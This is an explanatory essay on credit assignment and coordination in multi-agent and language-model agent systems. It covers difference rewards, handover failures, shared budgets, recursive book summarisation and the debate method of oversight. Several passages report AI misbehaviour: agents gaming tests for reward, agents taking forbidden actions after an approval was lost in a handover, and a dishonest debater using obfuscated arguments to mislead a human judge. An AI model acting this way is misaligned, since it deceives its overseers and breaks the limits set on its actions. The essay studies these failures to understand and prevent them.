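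Wolpert and Tumer make the same point with a global reward that is the product of two numbers, each controlled by one part. Raising one number increases the product if the other is positive and decreases it if the other is negative, so no reward based on one number alone can be right in both cases. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states the general result that a group usually can't have both factored rewards and perfect learnability for all its members.

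The exception is a task whose parts don't affect each other's value. If each agent had its own source and the global reward were the sum of their results, each agent's own result would be a factored and perfectly learnable reward. Planning a trip isn't such a task, because the value of a hotel room depends on when the flight lands.

When the two properties conflict, Wolpert and Tumer recommend giving factoredness more weight as the group approaches a stable state, because the group might otherwise settle in the wrong one.

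### Why the difference reward is factored

The difference reward keeps the team reward's factoredness and removes much of its noise. Write $a$ for what part $i$ does, $r$ for what all the other parts do, and $c$ for the default that replaces part $i$. Then

$$D_i(a, r) = G(a, r) - G(c, r)$$

If part $i$ switches from $a$ to $a'$ and the others stay the same, its reward changes by

$$[G(a', r) - G(c, r)] - [G(a, r) - G(c, r)] = G(a', r) - G(a, r)$$

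The default cancels, so part $i$'s reward and the global reward change in the same direction and by exactly the same amount. This holds for any subtracted term that part $i$ can't influence.

The subtraction also removes noise. Suppose 47 more agents work on sources other than A and B. Their results change the team reward every round, but these results appear in both $G(a, r)$ and $G(c, r)$ and cancel. The third agent's difference reward is still 0 for A and 10 for B.

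Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. The default can be an absence, as in the film, or some fixed action. The choice doesn't affect factoredness, but it does change the numbers. With two agents on A, the third agent's rewards are:

| What the designer subtracts | Reward for A | Reward for B |
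|---|---|---|
| Result without the third agent (10) | 0 | 10 |
| Result with the third agent on B (20) | −10 | 0 |
| Average of the results for A and B (15) | −5 | 5 |

B is better by 10 in every row. In a larger group, though, the default affects how much noise remains. *Optimal Payoff Functions* derives the last version, called the *aristocrat utility*, as the least noisy choice under fairly mild assumptions. It subtracts the average result over the agent's own possible actions, but that average depends on how often the agent takes each action, which changes as the agent learns. Wolpert and Tumer therefore suggest a fixed default close to the agent's average action, which usually worked better than removing the agent altogether. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) revisits the idea of subtracting an expected global reward.

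GRPO also subtracts an average, but every part can act differently from one rollout to the next, so the average doesn't remove the noise that the other parts add to a particular rollout. The aristocrat utility holds the other parts fixed and varies only one agent's action. Using it for language-model teams requires estimating how the task would have gone if that agent had acted differently.

Factoredness also does not guarantee that the global reward is a good measure of the whole task. If an agent raises the global reward by gaming the tests for a finished program, its difference reward rises by the same amount.

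### A bar with too many guests

Wolpert and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle from economics about people who all want to avoid a crowd. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. In the main version, a night with $x$ guests adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the global reward. This is highest with six guests, to reflect that people enjoy the bar less when it is too empty or too crowded.

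There are far too many agents for every night to be a good one. The best arrangement puts six agents, the ideal number, on each of six nights and overcrowds the seventh with the other 132.

The researchers compared three rewards. One divided each night's contribution equally among its guests. Another was the team reward. The third was a difference reward, with staying at home as the default. In typical examples after 2,000 weeks, the global reward was:

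| Reward for each agent | Global reward | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 3.25 | Spread evenly over all seven nights |
| Team reward | 6.01 | Still far from the best arrangement |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Six on each of six nights, 132 on the other |

The equal shares add up to the global reward, but they give agents the wrong incentive. An agent on the overcrowded night earns almost nothing. If it moves to a night with six guests, its share rises to 0.31, but that night's contribution to the global reward falls by about 0.03. The equal share therefore rewards a move that the difference reward penalises. When every agent follows the equal share, each of the seven nights ends up with about 24 guests, which is too many. Averaged over 50 runs, the global reward under equal shares fell as training went on.

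The team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In another version, in which only one night counted, the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues estimate that in the main version, the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward.

These agents were very simple. Each kept one running estimate per night and usually chose a night that had given high rewards before, so the speed advantage may be quite different for language models. But the problem with equal shares doesn't depend on the agents being simple, because a better learner would be quicker to find the move that raises its own reward.

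### When one part's choice changes another's

A difference reward is factored only if part $i$ can't influence the subtracted term, so the designer has to replace everything the part affects, including what other parts did in response. Suppose the root books a hotel after seeing the flight. If the designer replaces the flight but keeps the hotel, the imagined trip still contains a booking that the flight agent influenced.

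Wolpert and Tumer built a version of the bar problem to show how badly this can go. Each leader picks a night, and its two followers must attend the same night. In a simple two-night case, the group earns 1 if a leader and its followers attend on night 1 and 0 if they attend on night 0, so the leader should pick night 1.

The global reward also has a value for the case in which the leader attends on night 0 and the followers on night 1. This can never happen, but it matters for the calculation. Say its value is 3. If the designer replaces only the leader's choice with night 0, the leader's difference rewards are:

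- $1 - 3 = -2$ for picking night 1
- $0 - 0 = 0$ for picking night 0

The leader learns to pick night 0, which is worse for the group. If the designer also replaces the followers' choices, the leader earns $1 - 0 = 1$ for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so it no longer learns to pick night 0.

In a larger experiment with rewards chosen to make this mistake as harmful as possible, leaders whose difference rewards left out their followers drove the global reward to its minimum. The researchers then had a program find, for each agent, the two others whose attendance correlated most closely with its own and include them in the replacement. They switched the program on after 500 weeks in groups that had started with random guesses, and those groups soon reached the best result.

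### Rovers that got worse with training

Before training anything, Agogino and Tumer used factoredness and learnability to predict how well different rewards would work. In their simulation, 30 rovers drove around a flat area and observed points of interest. For each point, the global reward counted only the closest rover's observation, so a second rover at the same point usually added nothing. The local reward gave each rover credit for everything it observed, regardless of what the other rovers did.

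On a fixed map, 15 points worth 3 each lay on one side and a single point worth 10 lay on the other. Rovers with the local reward learned quickly but stopped improving at a mediocre result. In a strip between the two sides, the local reward mostly moved in the opposite direction from the global one, which kept rovers from crossing even when the group would have gained. Rovers with the team reward learned slowly but eventually did better than those with the local reward. Rovers with the difference reward did better than both.

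In a harder version, where 100 points appeared in new random places for every attempt, the group's results got worse as the rovers trained on the local reward. This is direct evidence that training on local rewards can harm the whole, although the policies were small neural networks. Rovers with the team reward also did poorly, and those with the difference reward did best.

The exact difference reward required the positions of all the other rovers. Another version considered only rovers within one move's distance, which was less than 3% of the area the exact version used. This reward wasn't fully factored, but it was easier to learn from near the points of interest. It beat the exact version on the fixed map and came second on the changing one. So a small loss of factoredness can be worth accepting if it makes a reward much easier to learn from.

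### When no part can improve the whole alone

Suppose one part of a program writes a file and another part reads it. Both can use an old format or a new one, and the global reward is:

| | Reader uses old format | Reader uses new format |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer uses old format** | 5 | 0 |
| **Writer uses new format** | 0 | 8 |

If both parts use the old format, neither gains by switching alone. The switch would break the program and reduce the global reward from 5 to 0, so a factored local reward would fall too. For example, with the old format as the default, each part's difference reward is $5 - 5 = 0$ if it stays and $0 - 5 = -5$ if it switches. The global reward therefore stays at 5, although 8 is possible.

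In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which nobody can gain by changing alone. Wolpert and Tumer prove that when local rewards are factored, every Nash equilibrium is a local maximum of the global reward, meaning that no single part can raise the global reward by changing alone. Several parts might still be able to raise it by changing together.

Agents try different actions during training, so both parts may sometimes switch in the same rollout. Suppose each independently uses the new format with probability $p$. Under the team reward, a part then earns $8p$ on average with the new format and $5(1-p)$ with the old one. The new format is better only if

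$$8p > 5(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.38$$

At $p = 0.1$, the new format earns 0.8 and the old one 4.5, so training makes the new format rarer. The difference reward gives the same threshold, because it leaves the gap between a part's two choices unchanged. Having one policy play both parts, as in RAO, doesn't help if the two copies still choose independently.

The threshold disappears if the root chooses the format and passes it to both parts. One decision then raises the whole from 5 to 8, but the root needs information showing that the two parts share a format.

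## Failures where parts meet and share limits

The writer and the reader in the last example can each pass their own tests and still fail together, because they use different file formats. A *handover* is the point where one part's output becomes another part's input. Both parts rely on assumptions about the output's format and meaning, the state the first part leaves things in, and when the next part can start. Developers usually test each part under its own assumptions, so the tests can't show that the other part's assumptions differ.

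### What a handover assumes

Language models still make format errors, even though format is the easiest assumption to check. *MASLab* (2025), a codebase for running teams of agents, analyzes the AgentVerse framework, in which a model must first list a fixed number of helper agents in a set format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors made up 22% to 57% of failures, depending on the question set.

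Differences in meaning are harder to notice. Suppose the Lisbon flight landed at 00:20 on 4 May. The flight agent would correctly report 4 May as the arrival date. A hotel agent that takes this as the first night would book a room from that afternoon, more than 12 hours too late.

Sometimes a sub-agent never receives the information it needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build working AI agents. An orchestrator delegates the programming to a sub-agent, which sees only the orchestrator's written request and the files in the workspace. In one set, 29 of 54 builds violated the required interface, which specifies the exact data the finished program must accept and return. In 25 failures involving a field in the program's reply, the orchestrator had never found out what the interface required. In other cases it knew a field's name but didn't pass it on. Claude Opus 4.8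 and GPT-5.5 each failed to pass on the name of the attachments field in 4 of 18 builds, while the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, always passed it on.

A handover can also come too early. In the office workflows of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), some agents delegated a step before its preconditions were met, so the next agent could not complete it. The whole task then failed even though several individual actions were correct. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that deadlock, in which agents wait for each other, was especially likely when agent teams worked on programming tasks with heavily interdependent steps.

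### Skills that end in the wrong place

Robotics researchers have studied the state that one part of a task leaves for the next. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a table and a chair. They divided each task into four skills, one for each piece the robot had to attach, and first trained the skills separately. In this training, the furniture pieces started within about 2 cm and 3 degrees of their standard positions. But while attaching one piece, the robot can knock the others outside this range, so the next skill may start in a state it has never trained on.

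An older method keeps training each skill from the states where the previous one ends. But a skill that can start from more states also tends to end in more states, so the next skill has even more to learn. On the chair, an agent trained this way learned the first three skills but not the last.

Lee and colleagues also changed where each skill ends. They trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish states from which the next skill had succeeded from states in which the current skill ended. The reward for skill $i$ then became

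$$R^i = \lambda_1 R^i_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R^i_{\text{demo}} + \lambda_3 R^i_{\text{end}}$$

where $R^i_{\text{task}}$ rewards the subtask itself, $R^i_{\text{demo}}$ rewards similarity to demonstrations, and the $\lambda$s are weights. $R^i_{\text{end}}$ is the discriminator's score for the state in which the skill successfully ends. It is high if that state looks like a good starting point for the next skill.

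With this extra reward, the robot completed the whole chair in 56% of attempts, up from 0% under the older method, and the whole table in 87%, up from 59%. A single policy trained on the undivided task for the same number of steps attached less than one piece on average. Dividing the task therefore helped a lot, but each skill also had to be rewarded for the state it left behind.

This reward resembles the exit values in Dietterich's maze, except that the algorithm learns it and looks only one skill ahead. The experiment was simulated, and the arm returned to its initial position after each piece, which removed one source of mismatch.

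### When local success guarantees team success

Neary and colleagues proved that separately trained parts are guaranteed to fit together under certain conditions. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*. In the theorem, the team's task is a *reward machine*, a diagram in which events move the team from state to state until it finishes and earns a reward of 1. Each agent can sense only some of the events. Merging the states an agent can't tell apart turns the team's machine into that agent's local reward machine.

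The theorem assumes that what happens to an agent depends only on its own state and actions and on events it can sense. The team then earns its reward if and only if every agent earns its local reward, as long as three conditions hold:

- The local machines, run side by side, behave exactly like the team's machine.
- An event counts for the team exactly when every agent that can sense it registers it.
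- The agents synchronise on shared events, so no agent moves on from an event that another has missed.

If $V_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ succeeds at its local task and there are $N$ agents, the team's probability of success $V$ lies between these bounds:

$$\max\{0,\; V_1 + \dots + V_N - (N-1)\} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min\{V_1, \dots, V_N\}$$

Suppose three parts each succeed in 90% of runs. If no two fail in the same run, their failures add up to 30% of runs, so the whole task succeeds in 70%. If they always fail together, the whole task succeeds in 90%.

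| Parts | Success rate of each | Lower bound | If failures are independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | about 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | about 0.36 | 0.95 |

A long chain of good parts can be unreliable even when the split is correct, and if the split is wrong, the lower bound no longer holds.

Corazza and colleagues give an example in which two agents have to switch on a generator during a flood. Agent 1 has to unlock a door and close a pipe to stop the flooding, in either order. Agent 2 has to wait until the door is unlocked and then switch on the generator. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, agent 2 may switch on the generator while the area is still flooding. Once agent 1 closes the pipe, both agents have earned their local rewards, but the team has failed. If this happened in every run, both agents would have a local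 success rate of 1, and the formula would give a team success rate of 1 when the real rate is 0.

The split would work if agent 2 could also sense whether the pipe was closed. In the simulated environment, a one-way ramp solves the problem instead, because agent 1 can't return to the pipe after it unlocks the door. Corazza and colleagues prove that the same bounds hold if the environment rules out every sequence of events on which the local and team results disagree. This weaker condition let them train the two agents separately, which took about a tenth as many steps as training one controller for both.

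The lower bound also fails if the agents don't synchronise. During separate training, a program simulates the signal that the door is open. If the real signal gets lost, agent 2 waits forever, however well it did in training. Similarly, if the airline moves the Lisbon flight to the next day and only the flight agent is told, the hotel agent keeps a booking that is correct for the old flight.

Developers of language-model agents rarely have a complete diagram of the task, so they usually can't check these conditions. They may also have measured each part's success rate on clean inputs, but in the whole task each part gets its inputs from other parts, and those inputs can change as the other parts train.

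### How often agent teams fail to coordinate

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types, and applies it to 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. About 44% of the failures were system design problems, such as agents ignoring the task description or repeating steps. About 32% were misalignment between agents, and 24% were missing or faulty checks of the result. In one run, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username was a phone number but didn't tell the supervisor, and the login failed.

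Two agents can fail together even when each could do its own job. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent added a different feature to the same codebase. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The researchers had written a joint solution in advance, so they knew the features were compatible.

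Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly increase success. In one failed run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the parameter values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving questions unanswered. These were leading models in 2025, and results from *AppSci-Bench* suggest stronger models lose less information at handovers.

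Failed runs alone can give a misleading picture, because successful runs contain mistakes too. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents discussed a question over multiple rounds. They then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones:

| Debates with this type of error | Successful | Failed |
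|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Failure to correct a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the failed debates differed mainly in how agents dealt with one another and with earlier mistakes. But all the agents in a debate work on the same question, so these percentages may not apply to tasks that developers divide into parts.

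Like *SpecBench*, all of these studies examined finished agents, so they don't show that local rewards caused the failures.

### Limits that no part owns

Parts can also cause a failure by exceeding a shared limit, even when they understand each other. Suppose four parts are each allowed to send 30 requests a minute to a service that can handle 100. They can all stay within their own limits and still send 120 in total. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *competitive resource overreach* for cases where each request is reasonable for the agent that makes it, but the total exceeds capacity.

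*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each validly decide to spend 6, for a total of 12. More checks between them don't help, because neither agent sees the total. In terms of Neary's theorem, the team's machine would have to count everyone's spending, but each local machine counts only one agent's.

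One solution is a central ledger that approves each expense only if the total stays within the budget. It has to check and record the expense in a single step, or two agents could both claim the same remaining money. Another is to divide the joint limit into quotas, such as 25 requests a minute for each of four parts that share a limit of 100. Quotas are less flexible, because a part that needs 40 requests in a busy minute has to wait even if the other three need only 10 each, which would bring the total to 70.

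When agents share a limited budget, somebody also has to decide whose work matters most. In *Worse Together* (2026), between 4 and 16 agents shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. Teams without a leader did worse than single-agent baselines at 8 and 16 users. Adding a leader told to rank the jobs by value helped, except in the largest teams.

Safety rules can have the same gap. Suppose a company's personnel agent is allowed to send salaries to its finance agent, and the finance agent is allowed to include costs in reports to suppliers. If each follows only its own department's rules, the salaries can end up outside the company. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in teams where each agent knew only its own domain's policy. In risky cases, violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. Violations were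 concentrated in cases where an agent acted on data from another domain without knowing that domain's rules. The more cautious models avoided more violations but completed fewer tasks.

Testing the agents one at a time can't rule out failures that arise when they work together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. The proof doesn't show how common such pairs are.

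### Written contracts between parts

Developers can write a contract that states what each side of a handoff may assume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed schema and a program can check that nothing is missing. A contract can also specify the state each part must leave behind, when the next part may start, and how much of a shared limit each part may use. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), for example, an orchestrator divides its budget among its workers so that their limits add up to no more than its own.

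It helps if agents can check each other's promises. The agents in *CooperBench* couldn't see each other's work, so Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents exchange evidence, such as the exact name and inputs of a new function, and test the combined program before declaring it safe.

A contract should also make clear which requirements are binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied tasks with an unmet condition, such as a missing approval. A reviewer agent identified the problem, and a second agent had to act on a summary, plan or note about it. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 episodes. The second agent never took the forbidden action when the handover passed on the reviewer's finding directly, but it did so in 60.8% of episodes when the handover left the problem for someone else to resolve, often acting on a note that still mentioned the missing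 approval.

Sun and colleagues then added four fields to 64 of the handovers: a stop label, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. The last three fields alone reduced them to 7.0%. The tasks were synthetic, and the second agent's instructions let it treat caveats as non-binding, so the problem may be less common in practice.

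Telling the second agent to check for authorisation also worked, with forbidden actions in only 1.6% of runs. But a developer who looked only at the final action wouldn't have noticed that the requirement was still missing or weakened in 95.3% of the handovers.

Even a good contract can't guarantee that the parts will work together. A program can check that the hotel agent has filled in the field for late check-in, but not that the hotel will have someone at the desk. Some agents in *CooperBench* agreed on an explicit contract and then applied it differently. Cemri and colleagues argue that standard message formats don't solve misalignment between agents. Rewarding a part for meeting its contract also adds another local reward, which the part can learn to game.

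A contract also can't include a requirement that its writer doesn't know about, like the reply fields that the orchestrators in *AppSci-Bench* never discovered. In the Lisbon example, the root could send the hotel agent the landing time of 23:50 and require late check-in. Both bookings would then meet the contract, but the traveller still couldn't get to the hotel if the last bus there left the airport at 23:30.

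## Parts that are sound and a whole that does not hold together

The last bus in the Lisbon example is a single fact, and a better contract could include it. Other requirements are harder to write down because they concern how all the pieces fit together. For example, someone can summarise every chapter of a novel accurately, combine the summaries and still miss what the novel is about.

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2021, when it trained its language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The experiment is still useful because the researchers rewarded each piece separately and then asked people who had read the book to judge the result.

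### A tree of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues employed labellers to write and judge summaries. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the short tasks the researchers used instead.

A program first cuts the book into short passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries, the model summarises the result, and this continues until a single summary is left, usually at the fourth level. Only the lowest level reads the book's own text. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

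| Level | Summaries per book | What the model summarises | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Second level | about 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Higher levels | a few | up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

For context, the model also reads earlier summaries from the same level, as many as fit into its window of 2,048 tokens.

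The same model worked at every level. It first learned to imitate the labellers' summaries. The labellers then compared pairs of its own summaries, a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the second model rated highly. Each summary was a separate episode, and no reward passed from one node of the tree to another, so a passage summary's reward stayed the same even if it caused a mistake in the summary of the whole book.

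The labellers judged each summary only against its direct input, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the lowest. If one of those contained an error, a summary that faithfully repeated it deserved full marks. So even the reward at the top of the tree didn't depend on whether the final summary matched the book.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. They chose a simpler method because the model could read only a little text at once, and because their preferred method would have complicated their software and made the labellers' work harder.

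### What readers of the whole books found

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, none of which the models had seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the labellers'.

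The local rewards did improve the summaries of whole books. The largest model trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat a model of the same size that had only imitated the labellers, although it had also trained on more data. But whole-book summaries still scored significantly lower than the summaries in any of the separate subtasks.

Many of the summaries read like a list of events. The labellers complained most about characters the model had mixed up. In one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Mo dies in a camper crash in the first paragraph and attends a wedding in the third. In the novel, Mo survives, and her friend Finn dies and watches the rest of the story as a ghost. Each paragraph makes sense by itself, but the summary got a 2. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

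### How details go wrong or disappear

Errors compound from level to level. An important event usually has to be kept through four rounds of summarising to appear in the final summary. Mistakes made at a low level can also be repeated in higher-level summaries, because the model never goes back to the book to check.

Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, so it wrote that someone had asked for her hand in marriage. At the next level of summarization, the input already mentions marriage, so the model cannot detect the mistake.

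Some details prove important only later. In a detective novel, a remark in the second chapter may turn out in the last chapter to identify the murderer. The model's extra context can't help, because it contains only summaries of earlier text. By the time the model reaches the last chapter, it has usually dropped the remark.

A book summary can miss a theme that runs through every chapter. Suppose each chapter summary has room for five points, and a wife's growing resentment is the sixth most important thing in every chapter. All the chapter summaries leave it out, although it may be the most important thing in the book. Replacing one of the five points with the resentment would lower a chapter summary's local reward but improve the final summary, so the local reward isn't "factored" in Wolpert and Tumer's terms.

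Telling every part what the whole is for can help. In a small trial, the researchers added a question about the book to the model's instructions at every level, so that it could keep details that mattered for the answer. They judged that 29 of 100 final outputs answered the question correctly, compared with 10 of 100 ordinary summaries. This required no new training, but the model had to reprocess the whole book for each question.

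### Inputs that drift during training

Training also changes the inputs that the parts give one another. Suppose labellers judge second-level summaries that the model wrote from its own passage summaries. Training on these judgements changes the model, which then writes different passage summaries, perhaps with fewer names or longer sentences. Its second-level inputs are then unlike the ones it trained on. Wu and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*. It is worse higher up the tree and later in the book, where the input depends on more of the model's earlier work.

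The researchers trained from the bottom up to limit the drift. They began with passages from the start of each book, added the first second-level summary, and moved on to the full tree once the results looked good enough. They didn't measure the drift systematically. More training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries at the second level, so the improved quality of the inputs seems to have mattered more than their unfamiliarity.

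Longer episodes covering more of the tree would have trained the model on inputs closer to those it would later receive, but the same computation would have covered fewer trees. Kimi's developers avoided this source of drift by freezing their sub-agents, which meant the sub-agents couldn't improve.

### Why training on the full tree did not help

A model trained only on the first second-level summary and the passages below it did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. The last large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

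The full-tree runs gave the model practice at every level, but they still rewarded each summary separately and against its direct input. They never rewarded the model for a good summary of the book, so their results don't show whether training on the whole is better than training on a part.

In an appendix, the researchers discuss what may have gone wrong. They had tuned the large models very little because each run was expensive. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which made the rewards for upper levels noisier.

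Another possible cause is the mix of tasks. Passage summaries made up only about a third of the training tasks in the full-tree runs, but they make up roughly nine in ten of the summaries in a book's tree. The best full-tree model did better at the upper levels than the model trained on the first part, but worse at the lower ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out for whole books. The disappointing later model was worse at every level, which the task mix doesn't explain well. Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

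They also did not train a model directly on whole books, which they thought would probably be infeasible. So the experiment can't separate the effect of local rewards from the effect of reading a book in pieces. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, reading in pieces is enough to explain the mistake. With a reward for the whole summary, the model still wouldn't have seen the missing text, though it might have learned to leave an ambiguous phrase ambiguous.

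### Arguments that pass one step at a time

Arguments can fail in the same way. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument if each saw only one step. Experts read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut them. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated single steps, and a claim passed only if every step did.

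In the setting Ought examined most closely, a step passed if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely right than wrong. Nine of the 25 false claims passed every step, and 12 of the 24 true claims failed. A stricter setting, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, let through only one false claim but rejected 14 true ones.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges overlooked the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, and the rebutting expert could not expose it with any single quotation.

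In eight of the nine failures, judges did not notice that some key evidence was missing. In other cases, a short quotation seemed to support a claim, but the rest of the review cancelled it out. The information the judges needed was spread over the whole text, like the themes in the novels. The judges were people, and nobody trained a model on their ratings, but process rewards rely on similar judgements of single steps.

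### Obfuscated arguments

A more troubling case is an argument that contains a mistake nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) encountered this problem while testing *debate*, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems defend opposing answers and break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, until a person can check a single one. Researchers hoped that an honest debater would lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

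The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but the test doesn't reveal what they are, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that such factors exist picks a number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no factor above X.

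The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which. If the debate moves to one of them, the dishonest debater splits it into two smaller ranges, and the same thing happens again. Almost every range the judge could end up checking contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of the argument's many steps are false. The judge can't rely on the honest debater's warning that the argument contains an error, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

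They don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. But they found they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying with human debaters. To construct one, a debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater then almost certainly has a false claim to build on, without knowing which one it is.

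Honest arguments can be just as long as these, which makes the two hard to tell apart. For one physics question, less than half of an honest argument contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Random checks help only if many steps are wrong. In an argument with 1,000 steps, a judge who checks ten will find a single false step 1% of the time. If 100 steps are false, the judge will find at least one about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks could find its flaws, for example because the conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong.

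Their debate rules already dealt with the kind of gap in the China example by letting a debater challenge whether a set of true claims supported the answer. This doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, where the steps do support the answer and the false one is deeper in the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, breaks its answer into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person checks a small claim. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it earns a reward that increases with the size of the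 error.

Suppose there are ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified debate with one round, the prover picks a subclaim and says the estimate is too low. It earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it earns

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

so the hidden flaw no longer brings the prover any reward. A prover that knows all ten subclaims are true earns 0.1 every time.

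Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the argument is obfuscated, without using vastly more computation than the prover. They also prove, under two assumptions about the argument, that an honest prover can win against any estimator.

One is that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion that the argument raises. The other is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

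$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho \cdot \epsilon$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. If eight out of twelve studies find that it works, two of the eight have to be wrong before the majority disappears. Overturning two of the eight at random gives each a one in four chance of being wrong and always destroys the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one error is enough to undermine it. Overturning one at random gives each a one in ten chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 10.

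The difference grows quickly with the depth of the argument. With $d$ levels, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For three levels, this is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. The estimator has to be very precise to separate honest from dishonest provers by such a small reward, and the proof's bound on its computation grows with the square of that precision. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few parts.

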